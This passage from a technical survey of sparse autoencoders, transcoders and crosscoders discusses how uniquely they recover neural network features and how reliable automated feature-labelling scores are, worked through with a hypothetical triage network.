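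One compromise is to give the encoder an extra layer. O'Neill and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,896 entries. The two-layer encoder left 5.5 percent of the variance unexplained with 31 active latents per token, compared with 6.1 percent and 36 latents for the ordinary encoder. Short descriptions of the two-layer encoder's latents also predicted their activity better. But 22 percent of its latents were dead, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary encoder. An iterative method did no better than the ordinary encoder, perhaps because it was poorly tuned.

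### From one layer to whole families of models

Bricken and colleagues began with the smallest model they did not understand, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail. More training data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret.

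In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to commercial models. Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary for GPT-4, which had 16 million entries according to O'Neill and colleagues. With the dictionary's reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 was still capable, but it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

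Since then, researchers have published collections that cover every layer of smaller open models:

| Collection | Models | Dictionary entries | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 35 billion | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
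| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7 to 8 billion | 16,000 or 65,000 for the smallest model | 80 or 160 for the smallest model |

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for studying problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Its largest dictionaries cover only a few layers of each model, and the last collection covers only the first nine layers of its largest model. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) used TopK encoders and discarded activation vectors of extreme size before training, which should limit the distortion that Delisle and Tan describe.

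Larger dictionaries generally preserve more of the model's performance. McDougall and colleagues found that widening a dictionary or allowing more active latents reduced the damage to performance. For attention outputs, however, He and colleagues found that a dictionary with 65,000 entries preserved performance less reliably than one with 16,000. They suspect the larger dictionary had split stable latents into less consistent ones.

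### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the output of the triage network's first stage might find a latent for "fever with confusion", but would not show how the network computed it. A transcoder has to compute that latent from the findings, so its encoder weights show which findings matter. It thus replaces the layer's thousands of mixed neurons with a sparse approximation of the same computation. If the observer also holds the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one transcoder's latents on the next one's becomes a weighted sum, which makes it much easier to trace a computation through the model. McDougall and colleagues also trained versions with an extra linear path from input to output, which handles the part of the layer's computation that is a plain weighted sum and leaves the rest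 to the latents. A cross-layer transcoder lets a latent contribute to the outputs of several later layers, so a feature that many layers pass along needs only one latent.

Crosscoders address features spread over several layers. An autoencoder trained on one layer may capture only a fragment of such a feature, and separate autoencoders for ten layers may each learn their own copy of it. A crosscoder joins the activation vectors from several layers, or from several models, into one long vector and reconstructs all of it with a single set of latents. Each latent has one coefficient shared across layers and a separate direction for each layer. In the version McDougall and colleagues trained, a latent can read from only one layer and write to that layer and later ones, because otherwise it could use information from later layers to reconstruct earlier ones. They covered four layers spaced through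 each model. Connecting every pair of layers makes the number of weights grow with the square of the number of layers, so they started from dictionaries trained on single layers and skipped entries that closely matched one they had already chosen.

### Which information survives the rewriting

A good reconstruction shows that the latents together hold most of the information in the activations, but not that any single latent holds something useful. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple autoencoder whose directions are at right angles. Rotating the whole dictionary changes every latent without changing any reconstruction. If the original latents stand for fever and cough, the rotated ones can mix them like the two units in the earlier example, where fever raised both by 0.71 and cough raised one and lowered the other. Someone who reads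 both latents still has all the information, but someone who reads only the first can't distinguish a patient with only a fever from one with only a cough.

A sparseness penalty usually rules out this rotation, because the rotation raises the total size of the coefficients for a patient with only a fever from 1 to 1.41. But if fever and cough always occurred together, the penalty would be lower for the rotated dictionary, which describes a patient with both using one latent at 1.41 instead of two at 1. A sparse autoencoder can therefore produce separate latents for two things only if they sometimes occur separately.

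Two autoencoders with equal error and equal sparseness can lose different information. Suppose that rash and low blood pressure are equally common and never occur in the same patient. If one autoencoder drops every rash and another drops every low blood pressure reading, their scores are identical, but only the first preserves the basis for the triage decision. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves a general version of this point and proposes a remedy, which is to add a term to the loss that compares how well weighted sums of the original activations and of the reconstruction can predict a wide range of quantities.

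On GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, about 32 of them active, this reduced the loss of readable information by 10.6 to 11.4 percent across three pairs of training runs, without increasing reconstruction error. Most of the randomly chosen quantities that Deshpande tested became easier to recover, but 9 or 10 percent became harder.

The improvement did not extend to every test. With the new reconstructions inserted, GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original model's than with the standard reconstructions. But on a test where the model must work out which of two named people receives something, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the standard ones. This is probably because the added term lets the observer choose new weights for interpreting the reconstruction, whereas the rest of GPT-2 has to process it with its existing weights. The information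 also did not become easier to find in single latents. In one pair of dictionaries for another model, Pythia-160M, classifiers that could use only five latents did slightly worse with the added term than without it.

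## Whether the recovered features are the system's own

A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary of directions whether or not the system stores information along them. If many different dictionaries fit the same activations equally well, a good fit is poor evidence that the system uses any particular one. A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, apart from trivial changes. Reordering the entries is a trivial change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that lengthening an entry and shrinking its coefficient to match is also trivial.

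*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a testable version of this idea. It defines an autoencoder as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, up to order and sign. Researchers can check for agreement by training twice, without needing a list of the language model's true features, which nobody has. Agreement is only a minimum requirement, since both runs may have made the same mistake.

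### When a code has only one sparse reading

Suppose first that the observer already knows the dictionary, and that two different lists of at most k active features produce the same activation vector. Subtracting one list from the other leaves a list of at most 2k features whose weighted sum is zero, so their directions are linearly dependent. If the dictionary contains no dependent set that small, the two lists cannot exist. Mathematicians call the size of the smallest dependent set the spark. A reading with k active features is therefore the only one that sparse if

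k < spark ÷ 2

Finding the spark of a large dictionary takes far too long, because it means checking a vast number of subsets. A cruder test needs only the largest overlap μ, which is the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring its sign:

k < ½ × (1 + 1/μ)

The code that fits five triage findings into two units gives each finding a direction in a plane. Any two of these directions are independent, but any three are dependent. The spark is therefore 3, which guarantees a unique reading only when k is below 1.5. The largest overlap between two directions is 0.809, which gives a limit of 1.12. Both tests therefore guarantee a unique reading only for patients with a single finding. As noted earlier, the sparsest reading of fever with rash is a mild cough, of strength 0.618. A penalty on the size of the coefficients favours the same false reading, because its total is 0.618 and the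 correct reading's total is 2.

The two tests can give very different limits for larger codes. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 units, the largest overlap is about 0.19, which guarantees a unique reading for only up to 3 active features. But any 768 of these directions are almost certain to be independent, so the spark is 769, which guarantees a unique reading for up to 384 active features. The spark test assumes exact activations, though. Two readings with hundreds of active features might produce activations so similar that a small reconstruction error hides the difference.

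### When the data determine the dictionary

An observer of a real network has to learn the dictionary too. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that the data determine the dictionary if it passes the spark test and the data contain enough varied combinations of its entries. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the data with equally few active entries must then match the true one, except possibly in the order and scale of its entries.

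Learning a dictionary can be easier than using it to identify which features are present. If each triage finding has a 5 percent chance of being present, nine in ten of the patients with any finding have exactly one. The activation vectors for patients with one finding lie along five directions, so an observer could discover the pentagon by plotting them. Even with the right dictionary, the observer could still mistake fever and rash for a mild cough. Nelson and colleagues prove a related result, that for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different entries for the same inputs.

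Hillar and Sommer's theorem fixes the size of the dictionary in advance, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, remove this requirement. They assume that a list of "atomic" features exists, that at most K of them are active for any input, and that every combination of K occurs with varied strengths. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must then use at least twice as many entries for some inputs. In their example, a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day invents one word for the pair. Describing a tree on its own then takes a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so the combined word saves nothing. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that atomic features exist.

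Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine results of this kind into an argument that sparse coding can recover a network's concepts:

1. A network trained to classify its inputs learns a linear code for the variables behind them.
2. If few variables are active at a time, sparse coding recovers them from that code.
3. Because the true variables are unknown, researchers check the result by measuring how well people understand the recovered ones.

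One piece of evidence for a linear code is that an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball are close to the sum of its activations for separate pictures of each. Ten further examples gave similar results.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem behind the linear code assumes as many units as variables, whereas superposition means having fewer units. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that if a classifier has fewer units than its task has dimensions, its best code is generally not linear. In their test on an 8-dimensional task, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones with 2, 4 or 6 units but not with 8 or 10. Sparse recovery still works if the correct labels depend on no more mixtures of the variables than there are units, but this condition is hard to establish for a task as broad as predicting text.

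The check on human understanding is reliable only if true features make more sense to people than mixtures of them do. If a network uses a feature that matches no human concept, the check could lead researchers to reject the right dictionary.

### Assumptions that real activations may break

The theorems depend on conditions that researchers can impose on artificial data but not on a trained network:

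| Assumption | How real activations may break it |
|---|---|
| Each feature is one direction | Some features, such as an object's orientation, may follow a curve |
| Features occur in varied combinations | Some occur only when another is present |
| The reconstruction is nearly exact | Dictionaries for language models leave part of the variance unexplained |
| Every feature occurs often enough to learn | Many features may be very rare |
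| Training finds the best dictionary | A one-pass encoder may lead training to a worse one |

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) quantifies how varied the combinations of features need to be. With n features, each one should be present in far less than 1/√n of any other's appearances. In a test with 256 features in 48 units, where 1/√n is 6.25 percent, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached that figure. With 10,000 features, 1/√n would be 1 percent. Features for "cat" and "animal" would break this rule however much text the researchers collected, because every text about cats is also about animals.

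### Different runs and different sizes

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents when their random starting weights differ. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared only about 30 percent of them. TopK autoencoders varied more from run to run than ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on activation size.

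Nelson and colleagues compared the coefficients as well as the directions. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on the small language model Pythia-160M. When they matched the latents of two runs as closely as possible, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.81. But only 40 percent of the latents active in either run for a given token were active in both, so the runs agreed on roughly 23 of the 40. Someone who explained the model's state by listing its active latents would therefore give a noticeably different list for each run.

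A larger dictionary can split a general latent into narrower ones, but Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that these are not basic units either. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and it broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts also make sense to people, so an observer cannot use readability to decide which level belongs to the model.

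Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They theorize that a dictionary too small for all the features keeps the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70 percent of the latents in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents, whereas principal component analysis usually gave no matches and never more than 15 percent.

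These results could be consistent with Paulo and Belrose's if common features recur reliably and rare ones are found by chance. However, the studies used different models. The 70 percent that persist are also only about 2,900 latents, or 2 percent of the largest dictionary, so their persistence is weak evidence about the other 98 percent.

The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is big enough to hold both it and its parts. Peng and colleagues tested this on latents for prefixes, places and species. As dictionaries grew, some general latents became harder to find and then easier again, and recovery at every level was best with 65,000 or 131,000 entries.

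### General features that go silent

Suppose that a network represents "rash" and "blisters" by two directions at right angles, and that blisters occur only in patients with a rash. Two dictionaries reconstruct every patient exactly:

| Patient | Entries "rash" and "blisters" | Entries "rash" and "blistering rash" |
|---|---|---|
| Rash without blisters | 1 active | 1 active |
| Rash with blisters | 2 active | 1 active |

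The dictionary with "blistering rash" is sparser, so training favours it. Its "rash" latent then does not activate for patients with a blistering rash, although the network represents the rash. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature. In one of its tests on artificial data, the general feature was present in 40 percent of inputs and the specific one in 60 percent of those. Separate latents for the two features would average 0.64 active per input, compared with 0.40 under absorption. This test used a BatchTopK autoencoder with no size penalty, so changing the penalty does not remove the problem.

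Absorption is especially misleading because the latent that fails to activate otherwise looks reliable. A latent for words that begin with S might respond to hundreds of such words but miss "short" because a separate latent for "short" already includes its first letter. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as proof that the information is absent. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, a large dictionary with a suitable number of active entries should recover both the general and the specific feature. Absorption helps the autoencoder most when it is allowed too few active entries.

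### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may not correspond to any single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Their interventions on Mistral 7B suggested that the model uses the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

When a network represents a variable as a circle, different sparse dictionaries can fit it equally well. Suppose the triage network also stores each patient's time of arrival as a position on a circle, and patients arrive evenly around the clock. A dictionary could cover the circle with 24 directions, one for each hour. Shifting every direction forward by twenty minutes would give 24 different latents with the same average error. Each latent would have a sensible label, such as "around 3 p.m.", but the network's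 own variable is the whole circle. Nelson and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders in general as covering curved surfaces with flat patches. They argue that the patches can still be identifiable under the right conditions, but data spread evenly around a circle don't favor one set of patches over another.

### Tests with known answers

With artificial data, researchers choose the features and can check whether an autoencoder finds them. In the 128-feature test mentioned earlier, a TopK autoencoder with too many active latents missed most of the features. A feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction matched it with a cosine of 0.9. The same test included Chen and colleagues' group bias adaptation, which adjusts each latent's offset until the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. This method recovered every feature when the chosen shares covered the features' true frequencies,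 but only 3.9 percent when they did not. TopK did better in another of Chen and colleagues' tests, where it recovered nearly all of 4,096 features with three active at a time.

Reconstruction error can point to the wrong number of active latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small network that compressed 32 features into 8 units and represented 22 of them well. A TopK autoencoder with 4 active latents recovered all 22 in each of three runs. Recovery precision was 0.23 with 9 active latents and 0.11 with 13. Yet reconstruction error with 13 was half that with 9, so choosing between those two by error alone would favor the less precise one.

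Rare features are the hardest to recover. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with about 20 features active at a time. The most common features appeared in 1 of every 16 inputs and the rarest in about 1 of every 316,000. All four autoencoders captured only the most frequent features. Peng and colleagues also predict that frequent features are recovered first, but in their theory features are omitted because the dictionary is too small, and these dictionaries had 3,200 entries, enough for every feature. The theory also assumes that training gets close to the best possible dictionary, which evidently did not happen here. A backdoor's trigger rarely occurs in ordinary text, so an auditor searching for one would need a feature that the dictionary is most likely to lack.

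Even a change of scale can alter the latents. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, built data from 16 directions in 8 dimensions, with two active at a time. They also made a stretched version of the space, in which some dimensions were up to 100 times as long relative to others. Stretching loses no information, but it makes an error along the longest dimension count 10,000 times as much as an equal error along the shortest. They scored each autoencoder by the average cosine between its directions and the true ones:

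| Space in which the features were sparse | Trained on stretched data | Trained on unstretched data |
|---|---|---|
| Unstretched | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Stretched | 0.84 | 0.48 |

An autoencoder did well only when its training data had the same scaling as the space where the features originated, and nobody knows that scaling for a real network.

### Useful dictionaries and unique ones

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that a dictionary may be useful without being unique. Nelson and colleagues support this with a comparison of four types of autoencoder on Pythia-160M. The overlap in active latents between runs ranged from 38 to 63 percent depending on the type, but all four types scored between 90.6 and 90.9 percent on a test of how well a few latents could pick out concepts chosen in advance. Some disagreements between dictionaries are also harmless. If one dictionary has an entry for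 rashes and another has several for kinds of rash, both can be right at different levels of detail. Chen and colleagues' definition of identifiability allows for this by accepting a group of entries whose weighted sum gives the original feature.

Other disagreements would change the explanation of a decision. In the five-in-two code, for example, mistaking the combination of low blood pressure and fever for mild confusion reverses the verdict. A dictionary that works well for searching or sorting texts may therefore be unsuitable for determining what a decision was based on.

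The other reply is that better assumptions restore uniqueness. Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders must nearly agree if their reconstruction error is low, the entries they use together are distinct enough, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They then changed the TopK design to fit the theory. They allowed negative coefficients, penalised overlap between entries that tend to be active together, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one:

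| Design | Overlap between runs, artificial data | Overlap between runs, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11 percent | 40 percent |
| With negative coefficients | 49 percent | 63 percent |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 49 percent | 53 percent |
| With a multi-step encoder as well | 99.7 percent | 38 percent |

The artificial data favoured the new designs because about half of the true coefficients were negative, and ordinary TopK cannot use the same entry for both positive and negative coefficients. On Pythia-160M, the multi-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to difficulties in training. Another possible reason is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sums of a few fixed directions.

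Assumptions about the system itself can also narrow the choice. For example, an observer who knows that findings are always either present or absent can rule out the mild cough. Zhou and Klindt prove that, under their model of the data, a network with exactly as many units as variables must give each variable its own unit if activity is non-negative and requires energy. Neurons plausibly meet the conditions on activity, but nobody knows how many variables a brain represents.

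Showing that the assumptions behind a fit are true of the network requires evidence from outside the fit, because a false assumption can also produce a unique answer. If two training runs both optimise for the sparsest dictionary, they will both produce an entry for "blistering rash" even when the network represents the rash and the blisters separately.

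## Testing what a feature means

The latents in a dictionary are unlabeled, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate a latent and propose a label, such as "fever". The label is a hypothesis about when the latent will be active. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for such hypotheses. Evidence is weak when the label fits only a few selected examples, and better when it correctly predicts which unseen inputs activate the latent and which don't. The best evidence comes from inputs designed to expose a wrong label, and from checks that the label fits this latent better than it fits similar latents.

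### How automated labelling works

A dictionary with a million entries is too large to label by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. Researchers usually follow a procedure that OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. They run the model being studied on a large amount of text and save the passages where each latent is most active. One language model, the explainer, reads some of these passages and writes a short description of the latent. Another, the judge, uses the description to predict the latent's activity in passages that the explainer hasn't seen.

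Researchers score the judge's predictions in several ways. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared the first four scores below, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed the last:

| Score | The judge's task | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | Predictions that rise and fall with the real activations |
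| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the latent | Telling active passages from inactive ones |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens fit the description | Finding the right tokens |
| Purity | Rate how well passages fit the description | Strong activations only where the concept is present |
| Ranking | Put three passages in order of activation | Predicting strength as well as presence |

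A label can do well on one score and badly on another. For example, if a latent is active only on the word "degrees" in notes about feverish patients, the label "fever" may pass detection because it identifies the right notes, but fail fuzzing because it points to the wrong word in them.

A wrong or incomplete label can pass a test if the passages are poorly chosen. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens would miss both triggers 99 percent of the time, and any label that predicted no activity in the sample would then look perfect. Testers therefore have to include passages that they know activate the latent. But if they use only the passages that activate it most strongly, and those all mention Socrates, the label "Socrates" passes even though the latent also responds to Los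 Angeles.

### A latent labelled "fever"

Suppose a language model reads hospital notes, and the strongest examples for one of its latents all concern feverish patients. The explainer labels the latent "fever", meaning that the patient has one. A tester collects 50 notes that activate the latent at various strengths, and 50 that don't. In one version of the test the inactive notes are random, and in the other they are hard negatives, inactive notes that resemble what the label describes:

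| Typical note | Label predicts | Latent is | Notes in random test | Notes in hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fever since Monday" | Active | Active | 40 | 40 |
| "Hay fever every spring" | Inactive | Active | 10 | 10 |
| "Temperature 39.5, shivering" | Active | Inactive | 1 | 35 |
| "Temperature normal" | Inactive | Inactive | 49 | 15 |

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the label predicts. In the random test, precision is 40/41, or 98 percent, and recall is 40/50, or 80 percent. In the hard test, recall is the same but precision falls to 40/75, or 53 percent. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, falls from 89 percent to 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

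The latent responds to the word "fever", not to the condition. The label "the word 'fever'" would be correct for every note in both tests. The difference matters to a doctor who wants to know whether the system detected a fever in a patient whose chart gives only a temperature.

Even the 98 percent precision is misleading, because half of the test notes activate the latent. If only 1 in 100 notes on the ward did, the label would correctly predict 80 of the 100 activations among 10,000 notes. If it were wrong about 1 in 50 inactive notes, as in the random test, it would also predict 198 activations that don't occur, so its precision would be only 29 percent.

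### High scores without reading the label

A judge can pass some tests of a feature's label without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents and their labels. The active examples were 17-token passages, usually centred on the strongest activation. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle (ninth) token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the labels, with active and inactive examples weighted equally.

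Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's code. With randomly placed marks in the inactive examples, the rule's accuracy was 0.880, and it beat the judges in only 523 of 1,001 tests. The judges also rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it was wrong. Their scores may therefore reflect the labels after all, but the test can't establish that.

A better check is to shuffle the labels among the latents. Chen did this with passages cut at random points, so that the judge could not use position as a clue. One judge's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right labels, and at 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels clearly carried information, although a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 percent of the variance.

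Scores also depend on which examples the researchers sample. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the procedure with different samples from the same texts. Average scores were fairly steady, but when latents were ranked by simulation, detection or purity, the top ten in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed. The autoencoder's design accounted for at most 11 percent of the variation in scores, and where it reached 11 percent, the choice of text accounted for 50 percent.

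This is a serious problem for papers that rank autoencoder designs by small differences in score. It is worse for someone explaining a single decision, because they need to trust the labels of particular latents, and a stable average score doesn't make any one label reliable.

The judges seem adequate. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's judgements matched human annotators' 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. But a judge that agrees with people can still give a bad label a high score if the test is too easy.

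### What people can recognise

Experiments with people can test a feature without any label. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) reports experiments in which participants looked at images that strongly activated either a neuron or an entry in a learned dictionary, then had to recognise the same pattern in a new image.

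Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people online for three experiments and analysed data from the 392 who passed checks on attention and completion time. They tested 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, along with a matching dictionary entry for each neuron. Each person saw either neurons or dictionary entries, and completed nine practice trials followed by 40 main trials. Each trial showed nine strongly activating images on the right, nine contrasting images on the left and two new images in the middle. Participants chose the new image that matched the ones on the right, so guessing would be correct half the time.

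The contrasting images in the first experiment barely activated the neuron or entry, which made some trials too easy. If the images on the left showed monkeys, a participant could reject the new image of a monkey without recognising any pattern on the right. The other two experiments used contrasting images from categories similar to those on the right, although Colin and colleagues think this only partly solved the problem.

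| Experiment | People analysed | Correct with dictionary | Correct with neurons | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original contrasts | 133 | 83.5 percent | 78.8 percent | 0.27 |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 130 | 85.1 percent | 76.2 percent | 0.42 |
| VGG16, similar categories | 129 | 81.5 percent | 77.1 percent | 0.22 |

Each effect size is the test's z value divided by the square root of the number of participants, and by the usual conventions the effects are small to medium. The largest advantage, 8.9 percentage points, appeared in a controlled experiment, so it probably wasn't due to participants just sorting images by category. But participants also did far better than chance with single neurons, which fits Cammarata's claim that many neurons are readable.

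Dictionary entries from deeper layers were easier to recognise, with a correlation of 0.35 between depth and accuracy in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the dictionary's advantage grows with depth. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, especially in VGG16, where chance could easily produce a gap between 0.38 and 0.24 with only about 80 neurons and entries.

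ResNet50 was easier for people to interpret than VGG16 by 3.6 points when they looked at dictionary entries, but there was no significant difference when they looked at neurons. ResNet50's dictionary entries were spread over more neurons, which is consistent with greater superposition, though features rotated away from the neurons could produce the same result without superposition.

Colin and colleagues learned their dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation instead of sparse autoencoders. This method builds activations from entries and coefficients that are never negative. For each neuron, they learned ten entries from the 300 images that activated it most, and chose the one that was most often strongest across those images. Their result shows that a dictionary can extract a clearer pattern from the images that most activate a neuron, but not that a typical entry in a large dictionary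 is equally clear. Participants also saw only strong activations, so they could not have found the equivalent of the "hay fever" notes.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A score that measures what a network has learned should be lower for an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, latents from the random copies got fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

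A network with random weights still gives each word a consistent starting vector, and traces of that vector probably survive in later layers. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for the word "fever", and a judge can correctly confirm its label, but this doesn't show that the network learned anything about fever.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words in every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. So the experiment shows that a high average score doesn't prove that features were learned, but it doesn't show that trained and random networks have equally meaningful latents.

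*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. One version kept every dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Its latents averaged 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

That restriction still lets a direction change substantially. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder could also learn freely. When the experimenters instead fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

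The near-tie therefore shows that the detection test can't tell a normal dictionary from a heavily restricted one, but it doesn't show that random latents are as readable as learned ones. The judge also only had to reject inactive passages chosen at random, and hard negatives, which resemble the active passages, might have separated the two dictionaries. The paper describes its results as a criticism of current tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

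Other scores pass similar checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents from an image model to concepts that people had marked in pictures. Its matching scores were clearly lower for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. But such scores can measure only matches to concepts that the annotators thought to include.

### Labels that fit several latents

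A label can predict when a latent is active without distinguishing that latent from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed labels that researchers had written for 722 latents from two language models. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of them shared a label with at least one other latent. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. On average, identifying a latent from its label was as uncertain as choosing among seven equally likely latents.

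McCann counted identical labels without testing how well they fit the latents, so some of the shared labels may be harmless. The 101 latents come from 18 layers across the two models, and a model could well represent plural nouns in many layers. The most common labels are also mostly about singular and plural words, so the collection may be too narrow to be representative of a whole dictionary. Some labels left out a difference that the labellers had noted, such as "algebra contexts".

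As a remedy, McCann proposes testing each label against the latents most similar to the one it describes. Suppose one latent is active for "fever" in adults' notes and another for "fever" in children's. The judge gets pairs of notes, one that activates only the first latent and one that activates only the second. The label "fever" doesn't help the judge tell them apart, so it scores about 0.5 even if its precision and recall are excellent for notes in general. McCann has not tried this test at scale. A label shared by several latents can still be true, but an explanation that mentions "the fever latent" should specify which one.

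Zhang and Wang judge a dictionary as a whole. They want its latents to form a set of "atomic interpretable units", which they define by five conditions rather than by a count:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- Each latent represents only one concept.
- No latent is dead.
- Few latents are active for any one input.

Researchers evaluated more than 600 autoencoders, paying particular attention to dominant latents, those with the largest average share of the total activation. On the ranking test, judges put all three passages in the right order 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest. Guessing would succeed 17 percent of the time, so dominant latents are still fairly readable. But the latents that take up most of an explanation tend to have slightly worse labels, which a simple average over all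 latents doesn't show. A large share of the activation doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model's output.

The dominant latents had more near-duplicates too. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. This is the reverse of McCann's problem, because different labels hide the fact that the latents add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction.

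Zhang and Wang found that many existing dictionaries fail to meet two of the five conditions. They can't show that a dictionary meeting all five exists, because they don't have a list of a language model's true concepts.

### Features nobody has a word for

Suppose a latent is active when the earlier triage score, which counts low blood pressure double, is exactly two. Eight of the 32 possible patients activate it: four with low blood pressure but neither fever nor confusion, and four with fever and confusion but normal blood pressure. No clinical term covers both groups, and the obvious labels do badly:

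| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Fever with confusion | 50 percent | 50 percent |

A latent that responded to eight arbitrary patients might get scores similar to those of a meaningful latent. Repeating the test wouldn't distinguish them, because each latent always responds the same way to the same patient. An observer could distinguish them by studying some of the patients and trying to predict each latent's response to the rest.

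The rule "the score is two" predicts every response of the first latent, but probably no simple rule would exactly fit an arbitrary set of eight patients. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight patients from 32, so an observer who tried a thousand simple rules would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one that exactly fitted a random set.

The observer doesn't have to put the rule into words. Colin and colleagues' participants could match images without naming what the images had in common, and the same task would work for a feature that has no name. If people fail, a small classifier trained on examples might succeed. It would have to be much simpler than the network and encoder combined, because those predict every latent perfectly, including meaningless ones. It should also do better on this latent than on latents from a randomised network, which can also have simple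 patterns.
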